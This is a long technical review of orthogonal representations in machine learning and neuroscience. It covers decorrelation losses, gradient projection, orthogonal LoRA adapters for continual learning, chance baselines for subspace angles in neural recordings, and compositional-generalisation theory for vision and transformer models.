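Decorrelation losses make features orthogonal in the statistical sense, meaning uncorrelated. They are common in self-supervised learning, which trains a network on unlabelled images. A typical method distorts each image in two ways, for example with different crops and colours, and trains the network to produce similar features for both versions. The network could do this trivially by giving every image the same features, so the method must prevent that.

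The method Barlow Twins uses a decorrelation loss, which Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Distortion-Disentangled Contrastive Learning*, write as

Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σₖ≠ᵢ Cᵢₖ².

Here Cᵢₖ is the correlation, over a batch of images, between feature i of the first copy and feature k of the second. The first term makes each feature agree across the two copies and rules out constant features, which have no correlation with anything. The second term, weighted by λ, discourages different features from carrying the same information.

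This loss doesn't distinguish a disentangled code from a rotated version of it. If distortions don't affect pitch or side, the loss is zero for a code with one unit for pitch and one for side. Rotating that code by 45 degrees keeps the loss at zero, because the units are still uncorrelated. In general, if C is the identity matrix, applying the same rotation to the features of both copies leaves C unchanged.

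When the true factors are correlated, the loss favours the wrong features. If height and weight have a correlation of 0.6, a code with one unit for each incurs a penalty of 2λ × 0.36. The network can avoid this penalty by replacing weight with "weight minus 0.6 times height" (in standardised units), which is uncorrelated with height and may be useful, but is a different feature from weight.

Training with this loss also removes information about any factor that the distortions change. If the copies have random colours, their features can match only if they don't depend on colour. Barlow Twins computes the loss on the output of an extra network called a projector, which users normally remove after training. The features they keep come from an earlier layer and may still be correlated.

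Wang and colleagues tried to keep some of the information that the distortions affect. They applied the usual loss to one part of the features and used a second loss to make the remaining part for one copy of an image orthogonal to the same part for the other copy. The two parts are orthogonal to each other even without this loss, because they use different units. The researchers compared their method with Barlow Twins and SimSiam, a related method, on three sets of small photographs, using two lengths of training. Accuracy improved in all twelve comparisons, by 0.01 to 3.65 percentage points, but seven of the gains were below 0.7 points.

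### Projecting weight updates away from old tasks

A network that learns one task after another often loses the ability to do the earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2023) explains that weights that solve the second task may not solve the first. One remedy is to allow only weight changes that are orthogonal to the directions that matter for earlier tasks.

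*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) introduced a simple method that computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights for each example from the old task. This gradient is the direction in which the output changes fastest. The method then removes these directions from every update for the new task.

Take a linear unit with three weights, whose output is the dot product of the weights with the input. For an old input a = (1, 2, 2), the gradient of the output is a itself. Suppose the new task's loss has the gradient g = (3, 0, 3). The projection step is then:

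1. Compute g · a = 3 + 0 + 6 = 9, and a · a = 9.
2. Subtract (9/9) × a from g, which leaves (2, −2, 1).
3. Check the angle: (2, −2, 1) · (1, 2, 2) = 2 − 4 + 2 = 0.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights change by (−0.2, 0.2, −0.1), and the output for the old input stays the same. An ordinary update would have changed it by −0.9. However, learning the new task is slower. To a first approximation, its loss falls by 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 instead of 0.1 × 18 = 1.8.

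*ONG* (2025) notes that the projected update is always a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step still lowers the new loss, unless nothing is left after the projection. The usual formula subtracts a separate projection for each stored direction, which is correct only if the stored directions are perpendicular to one another. For example, if the stored directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the new gradient is (1, 0), the formula gives (−0.36, −0.48). That isn't perpendicular to either stored direction, and following it would increase the new loss. The algorithm therefore has to make the directions perpendicular before storing them.

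Storing the gradients also takes a lot of memory. A classifier with *c* outputs and *n* examples has *n* × *c* gradients, each with one number per weight. The 2019 experiments on handwritten digits stored only 200 gradients per task. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that both the storage and the work per update grow with the number of gradients times the number of weights. For ten tasks and a network with a million weights, storing 200 gradients per task would take two billion numbers. In a nonlinear network, the method also protects old tasks only while the weights stay close to where the gradients were computed, because the gradients change as the weights move.

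*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) instead stores directions in the space of each layer's inputs. The gradient of a layer's weights is built from that layer's inputs, so these directions are enough to constrain it. If an update ΔW satisfies ΔWx = 0 for an old input x, it leaves the layer's response to x unchanged, however large the update is. The method keeps only the directions in which the old inputs vary most, so some forgetting is still possible.

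### Lost capacity and lost transfer

Each protected direction reduces what the network can learn. In the example, protecting the vector a leaves a plane of allowed updates. If a second task adds (2, 1, −2) as a protected direction, only multiples of (2, −2, 1) remain, and protecting that direction as well would stop learning. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of input directions, but a long enough series of varied tasks can use them up.

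Projection also blocks some useful changes. Suppose the old task still has some error, and moving the weights along −a would improve both tasks. The method removes that step entirely because it preserves the old outputs whether or not they were correct.

*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) argues that full protection is too restrictive and gives each stored direction an importance. If direction a had an importance of 0.75, the update in the example would keep a quarter of its component along a and become (2.25, −1.5, 1.5). The old output would change by −0.225, but the network would learn the new task faster.

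### Orthogonal adapters for language models

Recent work mostly applies these ideas to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original weights alone and learns an addition to them,

ΔW = BA.

The rows of A, often only 8 or 16, are the input directions that the adapter reads, and the columns of B are the output directions it writes to. O-LoRA (2023) trains a new adapter for each task and penalises AᵢAₜᵀ, the overlap between the input directions of an old adapter i and those of the new adapter t.

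*CoDe-LoRA* (Liu, Fang and He, 2026) compared this with several baselines on the language model T5. The numbers are average accuracies over all tasks at the end of training.

| Method | Shorter task series | Longer task series |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter for all tasks in turn | 43.7 | 1.4 |
| A new adapter per task, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| CoDe-LoRA | 80.4 | 79.1 |
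| All tasks trained together | 80.0 | 76.5 |

Orthogonality added 9.4 points on the shorter series of tasks and 8.4 on the longer one, but most of O-LoRA's advantage over a single adapter came from giving each task its own adapter.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the penalty hinders transfer between tasks. They define ρ as the share of an unconstrained update's squared length that lies in the input directions of earlier adapters, the part that strict orthogonality would discard. In the three-weight example, ρ is 9/18, or one half. In T5, it was only 5 to 6 percent without the penalty and about half a percent with it. Even so, removing the penalty raised the score for transfer to the next task from 43.70 to 49.45. This supports the idea that related tasks share useful directions, though the test used one task order and one random seed.

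CoDe-LoRA's results don't show that sharing is the better strategy. The method combines a shared adapter with a separate adapter for each task, and chooses between them based on how closely an input resembles the training examples of earlier tasks. The separate adapters alone scored 79.3 on the shorter series, close to the full method's 80.4. The shared adapter alone scored 75.6 on the shorter series and 65.0 on the longer one, no better than O-LoRA. It also uses orthogonal projection to add new tasks, and scales down the old ones to keep the total size bounded. After *t* tasks, each task's contribution has a weight of 1/√*t*, so after 16 tasks each has a quarter of its original strength.

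O-LoRA constrains a new adapter relative to old adapters, not old inputs, so the new adapter can still change the model's responses to those inputs. For example, if an old adapter responds to the direction (1, 0) and a new one to (0, 1), the two are orthogonal, but an old input of (1, 1) activates both. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) addresses the overlap between the adapters' outputs. It places a small trainable matrix between two large fixed matrices with orthonormal directions, so the interference between two tasks depends only on their small matrices, and training can penalise it directly.

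*SeqLoRA* (2026), a method for teaching image generators new concepts, makes the adapters' output directions perpendicular but learns them instead of fixing them in advance. According to the paper's analysis, interference depends on how much of a concept's variation the adapter fails to capture. Random fixed directions miss more of that variation on average than learned ones, even if all of them are perpendicular.

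The most direct test of orthogonal adapters for storing facts found no clear benefit. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time, each with a new adapter. They compared training with and without O-LoRA's penalty, keeping everything else the same. The penalty reduced the average overlap between the adapters' input directions from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7 percent with the penalty and 44.4 percent without it, a difference too small to establish a gain with only three runs of each.

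The overlap was already tiny, so the penalty had little to remove. The training examples had a far larger effect. In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others. Using varied examples for the later facts, instead of repeating a single statement, raised accuracy on the first fact by 37.6 points. At least in this setting, forgetting seems to depend more on what the later updates teach the model than on the angles between them.

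### Editing concepts in separate subspaces

Some editing methods leave the weights unchanged and modify the model's internal activity. *DSCA* (Das and Jena, 2026) does this for models that process both images and text. It groups similar inputs into concepts and uses principal component analysis to find a small subspace for each. Before finding the subspace for a new concept, it removes the parts of the activity that lie in earlier subspaces, so the subspaces stay approximately orthogonal. An edit then replaces the activity's coordinates in the relevant subspace. Single edits succeeded 98 percent of the time, and the success rate stayed above 95 percent after 1,000 edits in a row.

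Orthogonality may not be the main reason for these strong results. The method also selects which concepts to edit for each input, and it trains on other examples to keep their representations stable. Its edits don't strictly stay in their subspaces, because a final step scales the change separately for each unit. For example, a change of (1, 1) is perpendicular to (1, −1), but if the scaling removes the second entry, the result is (1, 0), which is no longer perpendicular to (1, −1).

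The method also has the same capacity limit as gradient projection. If each concept needs *r* directions in a space of *d* dimensions, at most *d*/*r* concepts can have fully orthogonal subspaces. A later concept has to use the remaining directions, even if it is closely related to an earlier concept and would otherwise share some of its directions.

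## How orthogonality is measured, and what chance alone produces

A training penalty can make a network's directions orthogonal. For a network trained without one, or for a brain, researchers have to estimate the angles from limited data. These estimates are often close to 90 degrees by chance, so an angle is hard to interpret without a chance baseline.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the cosine of the angle between two readout directions, which treats strong and weak signals alike. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) weights each direction by its signal strength, because a direction's angle has little effect on a readout's errors when activity barely varies along it. But in the networks and brain recordings it examined, almost all the variation in the weighted measure came from the angles.

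Researchers compare two subspaces using **principal angles**. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. If Q₁ and Q₂ each have perpendicular unit columns that span one of the subspaces, the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of these angles. A wall and a floor share a line, so their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees. The average of 45 degrees would not show that they share a line.

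The **alignment index** also takes account of how much the activity varies in each direction. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016), in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, used it to compare the activity of monkeys preparing to reach for a target with their activity during the reach. For conditions A and B, the index is

(variance of A captured by B's top *k* components) / (variance of A captured by A's own top *k* components),

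where the components come from principal component analysis. Suppose three units have variances of 4, 1 and 0 in condition A, and 0, 4 and 1 in condition B, with no correlations. With *k* = 2, B's components are units 2 and 3, which capture 1 of A's total variance of 5, so the index is 0.2. In the other direction, A's components capture 4 of B's 5, and the index is 0.8.

The index also depends on *k*. With *k* = 3, both indices in the example are 1 because the components span the whole space. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* notes that the index can be misleadingly low with *k* = 1, and uses 15 components. A large *k* may include directions that are mostly noise. To avoid this, *Hybrid dedicated and distributed coding in PMd/M1 provides separation and interaction* used held-out data to estimate that there were about three to five dimensions, then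 used four components for every dataset.

A fourth measure is whether a classifier trained in one condition works in another. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded from the hippocampus, an area involved in memory and navigation, in 21 epilepsy patients who chased prey in a video game. They trained a classifier to tell from neural activity whether the player was on the left or right of the screen. When they applied it to the prey's position, it was 73 percent accurate for the prey that the player went on to catch and 32 percent accurate for the prey that got away. Guessing would be 50 percent accurate, so the left-right direction was partly reversed for the prey that got away.

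The alignment indices for the same two comparisons were only 0.15 and 0.12. The two results are consistent because a classifier needs only a small overlap along one direction. Suppose a factor moves the activity up or down by five times the noise's standard deviation. A classifier whose direction is 80 degrees away from the factor's is still right 81 percent of the time. At 100 degrees it is right 19 percent of the time, and at 90 degrees, 50 percent. But an accuracy of 50 percent doesn't prove that the directions are perpendicular. If the average activity shifts between conditions, the activity for both left and right may fall on the same side of the classifier's boundary, even when the directions are parallel.

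### What random directions produce

The cosine between two random directions in *d* dimensions has a typical size of 1/√*d*. We can rotate the axes so that one direction lies along the first axis, which makes the cosine equal to the first entry of the other direction's unit vector. The squared entries of that vector add up to 1, so each averages 1/*d*, and a typical entry has a size of 1/√*d*. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this argument to get a baseline for text representations with 384 dimensions.

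| Dimensions | Typical size of the cosine | Typical angle |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 90° ± 18° |
| 100 | 0.10 | 90° ± 6° |
| 384 | 0.05 | 90° ± 3° |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 90° ± 2° |

An angle of 88 degrees between two directions in a population of 1,000 neurons is therefore unremarkable.

The number of neurons can overstate the number of dimensions, because neurons vary together. A better value for *d* is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the principal components. If 100 neurons vary equally along ten directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is 10. An angle of 75 degrees is then within the normal range for random directions, but it would look like significant overlap if we assumed 100 dimensions.

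The chance baseline also has to account for how the researcher chose which angle to report. In simulations, *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (2023) found that adding more random vectors barely changed their average correlation but raised the largest one. The first principal angle is selected in a similar way, because it is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. For two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 100-dimensional space, the first principal angle averages about 57 degrees, while the last is close to 90.

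### How noise pushes angles towards 90 degrees

An estimated direction is the true direction plus an error. In a large population, the errors in two separate estimates are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true directions. They add almost nothing to the dot product, but they make both vectors longer, so the cosine shrinks:

measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁r₂).

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two estimates. An estimate's reliability is the share of its squared length that comes from the true direction. If the true angle is 45 degrees and both reliabilities are 0.3, the measured cosine is 0.707 × 0.3 = 0.212, or an angle of 78 degrees. At these reliabilities, even two estimates of the same direction would appear 73 degrees apart.

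To correct for noise, researchers can divide the measured cosine by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two estimated directions. Charles Spearman proposed the same correction for correlations in 1904. To find each reliability, researchers can split the trials into two halves, estimate the direction from each half, and take the cosine *c* between the two estimates. The reliability of the full dataset is then about 2*c*/(1 + *c*), so a cosine of 0.18 between the halves implies a reliability of about 0.3.

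The correction magnifies any error in the measured cosine. With 100 neurons, that error is typically about 0.1, and dividing by 0.3 increases it to about 0.33. A corrected cosine that should be 0.71 could then easily come out as 0.38 (68 degrees) or as more than 1, which is impossible.

The correction also assumes that the errors in the two halves are independent. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) shows that comparing separate trials doesn't remove noise that persists across them, such as slow drift in the recording. This noise inflates the agreement between the two halves, so the correction is too small.

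Noise that two estimates share within a trial can bias the result upward or downward, as *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves for a related measure of similarity. For example, a researcher might subtract the same baseline C from the responses to A and B. If all three averages are pure noise of equal size, A − C and B − C have a cosine of about 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees. Using C − B instead gives an angle of about 120 degrees. Separate baseline trials for each direction would avoid this problem.

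Recording too few neurons has an effect similar to noise. Centred kernel alignment is a common measure of how similarly two systems arrange the same inputs. According to a formula in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025), if two representations each have a participation ratio of 51, one standard estimate of this measure is half the true value with 50 neurons sampled from each, and 91 percent of it with 500.

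### Controls and what they rule out

Shuffling the trial labels breaks the link between activity and factor, so repeating the analysis on shuffled data gives the angles to expect without a signal. *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain*, for example, compares the angles between decision and stimulus subspaces in monkeys to the angles from shuffled data. An angle well below the shuffled ones is evidence of overlap, but one that matches them could mean that the factors are separate or the directions are mostly noise. Researchers should therefore also check that they can decode both factors.

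Elsayed and colleagues used a stricter baseline. They drew random ten-dimensional subspaces from the overall covariance of their data, so that directions with more activity were more likely to appear. The preparation and movement subspaces overlapped less than these random ones did, and less than they did in four existing models of motor cortex. A plausible model therefore doesn't necessarily produce this result.

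Even with this baseline, noise can look like orthogonality. Suppose a researcher measures the same code twice, so noisily that the two sets of ten components are almost unrelated. The pooled data then have 20 dimensions, and random ten-dimensional subspaces drawn from them capture about half of each other's variance. The two measured sets capture almost none of each other's variance, so a single code would look "more orthogonal than chance".

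A split-half ceiling addresses noise by measuring how similar two measurements of the same code are. In *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2022), monkeys chose between two gambles, one on each side of a screen. In all five brain areas, the directions for the left and right gambles' values differed by more than noise could explain. In four of the areas, the two directions were also positively correlated. Johnston and colleagues therefore call the subspaces semi-orthogonal.

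The ceiling makes the hippocampal recordings harder to interpret. Chericoni and colleagues compared each neuron's map of the player's position with its map of the caught prey's position. The average similarity was 0.13 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but even maps of the same factor from two halves of the data had a similarity of only about 0.22, so the codes may be less close to orthogonal than 0.13 seems to suggest. They also compared how pairs of neurons varied together. The two halves of the player data were more alike than the player and caught-prey data in only 48 percent of random splits, so this test gives no evidence that the two codes differ. The test does give evidence of a difference for the prey that escaped, because the two halves were more alike in every split. Shared noise may have affected both comparisons, because the player and prey maps came from the same trials.

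For an artificial network, the natural control is the same network before training. A wide linear layer with random weights roughly preserves the angles between its inputs, so if two factors change different pixels, their directions will be nearly perpendicular in that layer even before training. In trained vision models, researchers can therefore attribute to training only the difference between the angles they measure and those in the untrained network.

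### Methods that look for right angles

Some methods return perpendicular directions whatever the data. Bayones and colleagues point out that principal component analysis is one of them. Demixed principal component analysis, which separates activity by task variable, doesn't force the subspaces for different variables to be perpendicular, so finding that they are perpendicular is more informative.

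Elsayed and colleagues also used a method that always returns two orthogonal subspaces, so the test is how much of the activity those subspaces capture. If both codes lay along (1, 0), for example, the method would have to assign one of them to (0, 1), where it has no variance. In the two monkeys, two preparation dimensions captured 68 and 70 percent of the variance during preparation, and four movement dimensions captured 66 and 73 percent during movement. Each subspace also had little activity during the other period, which the method did not require.

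Tang, Herikstad and colleagues (2020), in *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation*, looked for statistical independence instead. They treated monkeys' prefrontal activity during two waiting periods as a mixture of a memory signal and a movement-planning signal, and searched for the separation that gave the two signals the least mutual information. Mutual information fell from 0.33 to 0.08 bits, but some fall is expected because the search minimises it. Better evidence for the separation is that the planning signal had a correlation of 0.62 with one they extracted using activity just before the eye movement.

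### The chickadee hippocampus

In *Geometric Phase Transition Enables Extreme Hippocampal Memory Capacity*, Raju (2026) reanalysed recordings from the hippocampus of black-capped chickadees to compare the activity of excitatory neurons, which activate other cells, and inhibitory neurons, which suppress them. For each session, Raju took up to three main patterns in how each cell type's firing varied across the arena and computed the principal angles between the two sets. The angles averaged 14, 64 and 82 degrees.

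Raju describes this as one shared dimension and two orthogonal ones, and argues that inhibitory neurons push memories apart. But the paper also notes that random subspaces would give a third angle of about 83 degrees. The measured 82 degrees is therefore consistent with two unrelated sets of patterns, and doesn't show that anything pushes them apart.

The second angle doesn't show this either. In a space of roughly ten dimensions, random three-dimensional subspaces have a third angle of about 83 degrees, and their first two angles average about 40 and 60 degrees. Only the 14-degree angle is far below this baseline, and it is evidence of overlap. In a space with 300 dimensions, all three random angles would be above 80 degrees, so the 64-degree angle would also suggest overlap.

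The sample was also small. Some sessions had only three neurons of one type, and under the formula in Raju's methods, these sessions yield two angles instead of three. So at most 12 of the 21 sessions could have contributed to the third angle.

### What different claims require

To claim that two codes differ, a study must find a larger angle between them than noise alone would produce between two measurements of the same code. The angle doesn't have to be 90 degrees. Johnston and colleagues' results support this kind of claim. To claim that learning, evolution or a circuit has actively separated two codes, a study must find more separation than chance would produce, as measured with random subspaces that match the data or, for a network, with its untrained version. Elsayed and colleagues' results show more separation than matched random subspaces do, but the chickadee angles don't.

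If the claim is only that one signal doesn't leak into an uncorrected readout of another, it doesn't matter whether the right angle between them arose by chance or through learning. The true angle just has to be close enough to 90 degrees, for example between about 84 and 96 degrees to keep leakage below 10 percent.

Failing to find a significant difference from 90 degrees isn't enough to establish that two directions are orthogonal. *Continuous multiplexed population representations of task context* reports an average angle of 91 ± 3 degrees between the directions for sights and sounds in mouse visual cortex, and calls them orthogonal because the average didn't differ significantly from 90. The data are compatible with measured averages from roughly 84 to 98 degrees. If the two estimated directions each had a reliability of 0.3, a measured angle of 84 degrees would mean a true angle of about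 70. In the same mice, the angles between the stimulus and choice directions were 58 and 65 degrees, so the method could detect overlap. Independent noise can't explain angles that low, but the task might, because the correct choice depended on the stimulus.

Measuring the angle between subspaces cannot show that an animal or a network benefits from their separation. Tang and colleagues found less information about the target in both subspaces when monkeys made errors, which suggests that the information matters but isn't evidence that the angle does. Johnston and colleagues found a more direct link between angle and behaviour, as monkeys chose the worse gamble more often in sessions where the two value subspaces were less orthogonal. Sessions may differ in other ways, though, so the strongest test is to change the angle and see whether behaviour changes. Miller and colleagues did this in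 a language model by penalising overlap between its features, but doing so in a brain is much harder.

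## Orthogonal subspaces that networks learn without being told to

Some networks develop nearly perpendicular directions for different factors even though their training didn't penalise the angles between them. The task may require this, or training may tend to find compact codes, in which each factor has a few dimensions to itself. Chance also produces angles near 90 degrees, so the angles alone don't establish either explanation.

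### What new combinations require

A network generalises compositionally if it can handle familiar parts in unfamiliar combinations. Photographs often show a cat on a person and almost never a person on a cat, but a good image model should recognise the person and the cat in both. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Arnas Uselis, Andrea Dittadi and Seong Joon Oh derive what a representation must look like if this is to work. They assume that an encoder turns each image into a vector, and that someone then trains a linear readout for each concept on some of the possible combinations. Their concepts are factors with a fixed list of values. They set three requirements:

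- **Divisibility:** for every combination of values, there is a region of the space where the readouts give exactly that combination.
- **Transferability:** readouts trained on any valid training set are correct for every combination, including the ones left out.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different valid sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, so the argument relies only on transferability and stability. The theorem covers *k* concepts with two values each and allows two definitions of a valid training set. Under the first, the set can be any 2^(*k*−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half of the total. Under the second, it is an anchor combination plus the *k* combinations that differ from it in one concept. With ten concepts, the first definition requires 513 of the 1,024 combinations and the second requires 11.

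If the requirements hold, the code must have a linear factorisation, meaning that the vector for each combination of concept values is a sum of one vector per value. Changing one concept from one value to another then adds the same difference vector, whatever the other concepts' values are. The difference vectors for separate concepts must be perpendicular. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that a code with these two properties meets all three requirements.

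### The proof with four sounds

The pitch-and-side example is enough to follow the proof. With two concepts, a valid training set is any three of the four sounds.

The proof uses the known result that, if a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on the usual classification loss turns the readout towards the boundary with the widest margin. This boundary crosses the midpoint of the shortest line between the classes at a right angle. The weights keep growing, because larger weights always lower the loss, so the proof rescales them until the two ends of that line score +1 and −1.

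1. Leave out the low sound from the left. The only low sound in training is now the one from the right, so the shortest line for pitch must end there, and that sound scores exactly −1. Leaving out each of the other sounds in turn puts every sound in this position once. Stability keeps the readout the same throughout, so both high sounds score +1 for pitch and both low sounds score −1. The same argument applies to side.
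2. With low-left missing, the shortest line runs from low-right to a point P somewhere between the two high sounds. With high-left missing, it runs from a point Q between the two low sounds to high-right. Because the readout is the same, both lines have the same length and direction, which means that P + Q = high-right + low-right.
3. High-right and low-right each score +1 for side, so the side scores of P and Q must add up to 2. A point between a left sound and a right sound scores less than +1 unless it is the right sound itself. P is therefore high-right and Q is low-right.
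4. The pitch weights therefore point from low-right to high-right. The same steps for the left sounds give a difference of the same length and direction, so the four sounds form a parallelogram. Changing the side leaves the pitch score unchanged, so the side difference is perpendicular to the pitch weights, and the parallelogram is a rectangle.

### How much depends on identical predictions

In the oblique code, pitch lies along (1, 0) and side along (0.6, 0.8). Because these directions aren't at right angles, a readout trained without low-right can misclassify it. The shortest line between the low and high training sounds runs from low-left at (−1.6, −0.8) to high-left at (0.4, −0.8), so the boundary is where unit 1 equals −0.6. Low-right is at (−0.4, 0.8), just past the boundary, so the readout classifies it as high. A correct linear readout exists, but training on the other three sounds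 doesn't produce it.

A short calculation shows that, for two equally strong factors, this error happens only at angles below 60 degrees or above 120. At 70 degrees, a readout trained on any three sounds classifies the fourth correctly, although the scores vary with the choice of training sounds. Transferability is therefore possible over a wide range of angles in this case, and only stability requires exactly 90 degrees.

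The range narrows as the number of concepts grows. For equally strong factors, some anchor set produces an error once the absolute cosines between one concept's direction and all the others add up to more than 0.5. With 12 concepts, this happens even when each cosine is only 0.05, an angle of about 87 degrees. So an encoder that must support many concepts needs nearly perpendicular directions even without stability, at least if its readouts must work for the least favourable training set.

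Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and suggest studying approximate versions. They need some condition of this kind because perfect readout accuracy doesn't imply a linear factorisation. In one code they constructed, linear readouts recovered both of two concepts perfectly, but the best sum of per-concept vectors explained only 32% of the variance (R² = 0.32).

### The other premises

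The theorem applies to concepts with two values. When concepts have more values, linear factorisation still makes it possible to construct correct readouts, but ordinary training may not find them.

The readouts must also be linear. In the proof, any nonlinear layers after a network's encoder count as part of the encoder, so the conclusion applies only to the last hidden layer. Earlier layers can have any geometry. Some restriction on the readout is necessary, because a sufficiently flexible one could memorise the answer for every combination.

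The assumption of a fixed encoder is more limiting. The theorem assumes that the readouts are retrained on different sets of combinations while the encoder stays the same. The encoder must therefore already put the unseen combinations in the right places, which is arguably the hardest part of compositional generalisation. In practice, engineers train the encoder once, on a single dataset. The theorem describes a successful encoder but doesn't establish whether training on limited data will produce one.

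A network can also recognise the parts of a scene without representing how they fit together. If the concepts are "contains a cat" and "contains a person", an additive code gives the same vector for a cat on a person and a person on a cat. Telling the images apart would require a further concept, such as whether the cat is on top. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a simple list of concepts doesn't capture relations like this.

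### At least one dimension per concept

The paper also proves that *k* concepts need at least *k* dimensions if linear readouts are to recover every combination. Three binary concepts, for example, have eight combinations, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions. In general, *k* flat boundaries in fewer than *k* dimensions make fewer than 2^*k* regions. (This doesn't rule out superposition, which relies on most combinations of features never occurring.)

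The minimum number of dimensions doesn't depend on how many values each concept has, because a concept's values can all lie along one line. Six concepts with ten values each could fit in six dimensions. However, if each readout had to give one fixed score for a match and another for every mismatch, the same concepts would need 1 + 6 × 9 = 55 dimensions. In experiments with synthetic data, networks came closest to the minimum when trained with the standard loss for choosing among several values. With a loss that treats each value as a separate yes-or-no question, they typically needed about 2*k* dimensions for *k* concepts.

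### What trained vision models look like

Uselis and colleagues then examined more than two dozen pretrained vision models. Some were from the CLIP and SigLIP families, which learn to match images with captions, and others were from the DINO family, which learns from images alone. The main test images came from three collections with four to seven known concepts, such as an object's shape, size, colour and position. To find the vector for each value of a concept, the researchers averaged the model's output over all images with that value.

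The models only partly fit the theory. Sums of per-concept vectors predicted the models' activity with an R² of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The researchers first rescaled the activity to vary equally in every direction, because a few high-variance directions can otherwise inflate R². In one of their synthetic examples, a code with no information about one of its two concepts scored 0.991 before rescaling and 0.564 after it. So a score near 0.5 may mean the code is additive in some directions and not in others.

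The average absolute cosine between directions for different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, or about 83 to 85 degrees. In an untrained network it was 0.32, or about 71 degrees. Directions for different values of the same concept were much more alike, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.55.

The untrained network is a useful control, but it doesn't show why the cosines fell. Random directions in *d* dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.8/√*d*, which is 0.32 in about six effective dimensions and 0.10 in about 64. Training may have reduced the overlap simply by spreading the images over more dimensions. Comparing the concept directions with random directions drawn from each model's activity would help distinguish this from a specific tendency to separate concepts.

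The researchers tested generalisation by training linear readouts on 10 percent of the combinations and testing them on others. Models with a higher R² were more accurate on the unseen combinations in all three collections, and the untrained network did badly on both measures. The relationship was weaker where most models were close to perfect. The two measures aren't fully independent, because the researchers computed R² within the space spanned by the same readouts they were testing. The correlation also links accuracy to additivity rather than to the angles.

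### Does disentanglement help generalisation?

Earlier experiments had mixed results. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero and colleagues (2021) trained VAEs on images that left out some combinations of factors, then tested whether the models could reconstruct images with those combinations. The models generalised only weakly, however disentangled they were. Decoders given perfectly disentangled factors as input also generalised weakly.

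*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* describes a similar failure. Its networks received a horizontal and a vertical position as separate inputs and had to draw a spot there. They failed at positions missing from training because later layers mixed the two inputs.

Other results are more favourable. In a 2021 study of images of a robot, Dittadi and colleagues found that more disentangled VAEs tended to support better predictions on unfamiliar data. In 2024, Abbasi and colleagues found that CLIP models with more disentangled representations were better at recognising unusual pairs of attributes and objects. But they located the directions for attributes and objects by giving CLIP isolated words or images of isolated concepts, and Uselis and colleagues point out that this assumes CLIP represents a combination as the sum of its parts.

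Much of the disagreement may come from differences in the networks' tasks. The theorem is about reading concepts from a vector. Drawing an image from that vector is a separate problem, and a decoder can fail at it even if the vector is perfectly organised. A later study by Montero and colleagues found that encoders failed too, often putting unseen combinations in the wrong part of the latent space. A code that is disentangled for the combinations in training may therefore not be disentangled for unseen ones, as the theorem's assumption about the encoder requires.

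### Transformers that track hidden processes separately

Networks may also learn orthogonal subspaces because this makes their representations more compact. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained small ones to predict the next symbol, or token, in sequences produced by five hidden processes running in parallel.

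At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. The researchers replaced each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations with an arbitrary number. The network might receive token 347, for example, with nothing to indicate that it stood for five symbols.

To predict well, the network has to track what the sequence so far implies about each of the five processes. Three of them have three hidden states each, and two probabilities are enough to track each of these processes because the probabilities of its three states add up to 1. The other two aren't ordinary three-state processes, but each also needs two numbers. Tracking the five separately therefore takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while a joint code that gives a probability to each combination of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

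A smaller case shows why a joint code needs more dimensions even when the processes are independent. Suppose two processes have two states each, with probabilities *p* and *q* of being in their first states. The joint code contains the product *pq*, which isn't a weighted sum of *p* and *q*. As *p* and *q* vary, the joint code therefore traces a curved surface that spans three dimensions, while the factored code (*p*, *q*) contains the same information in two.

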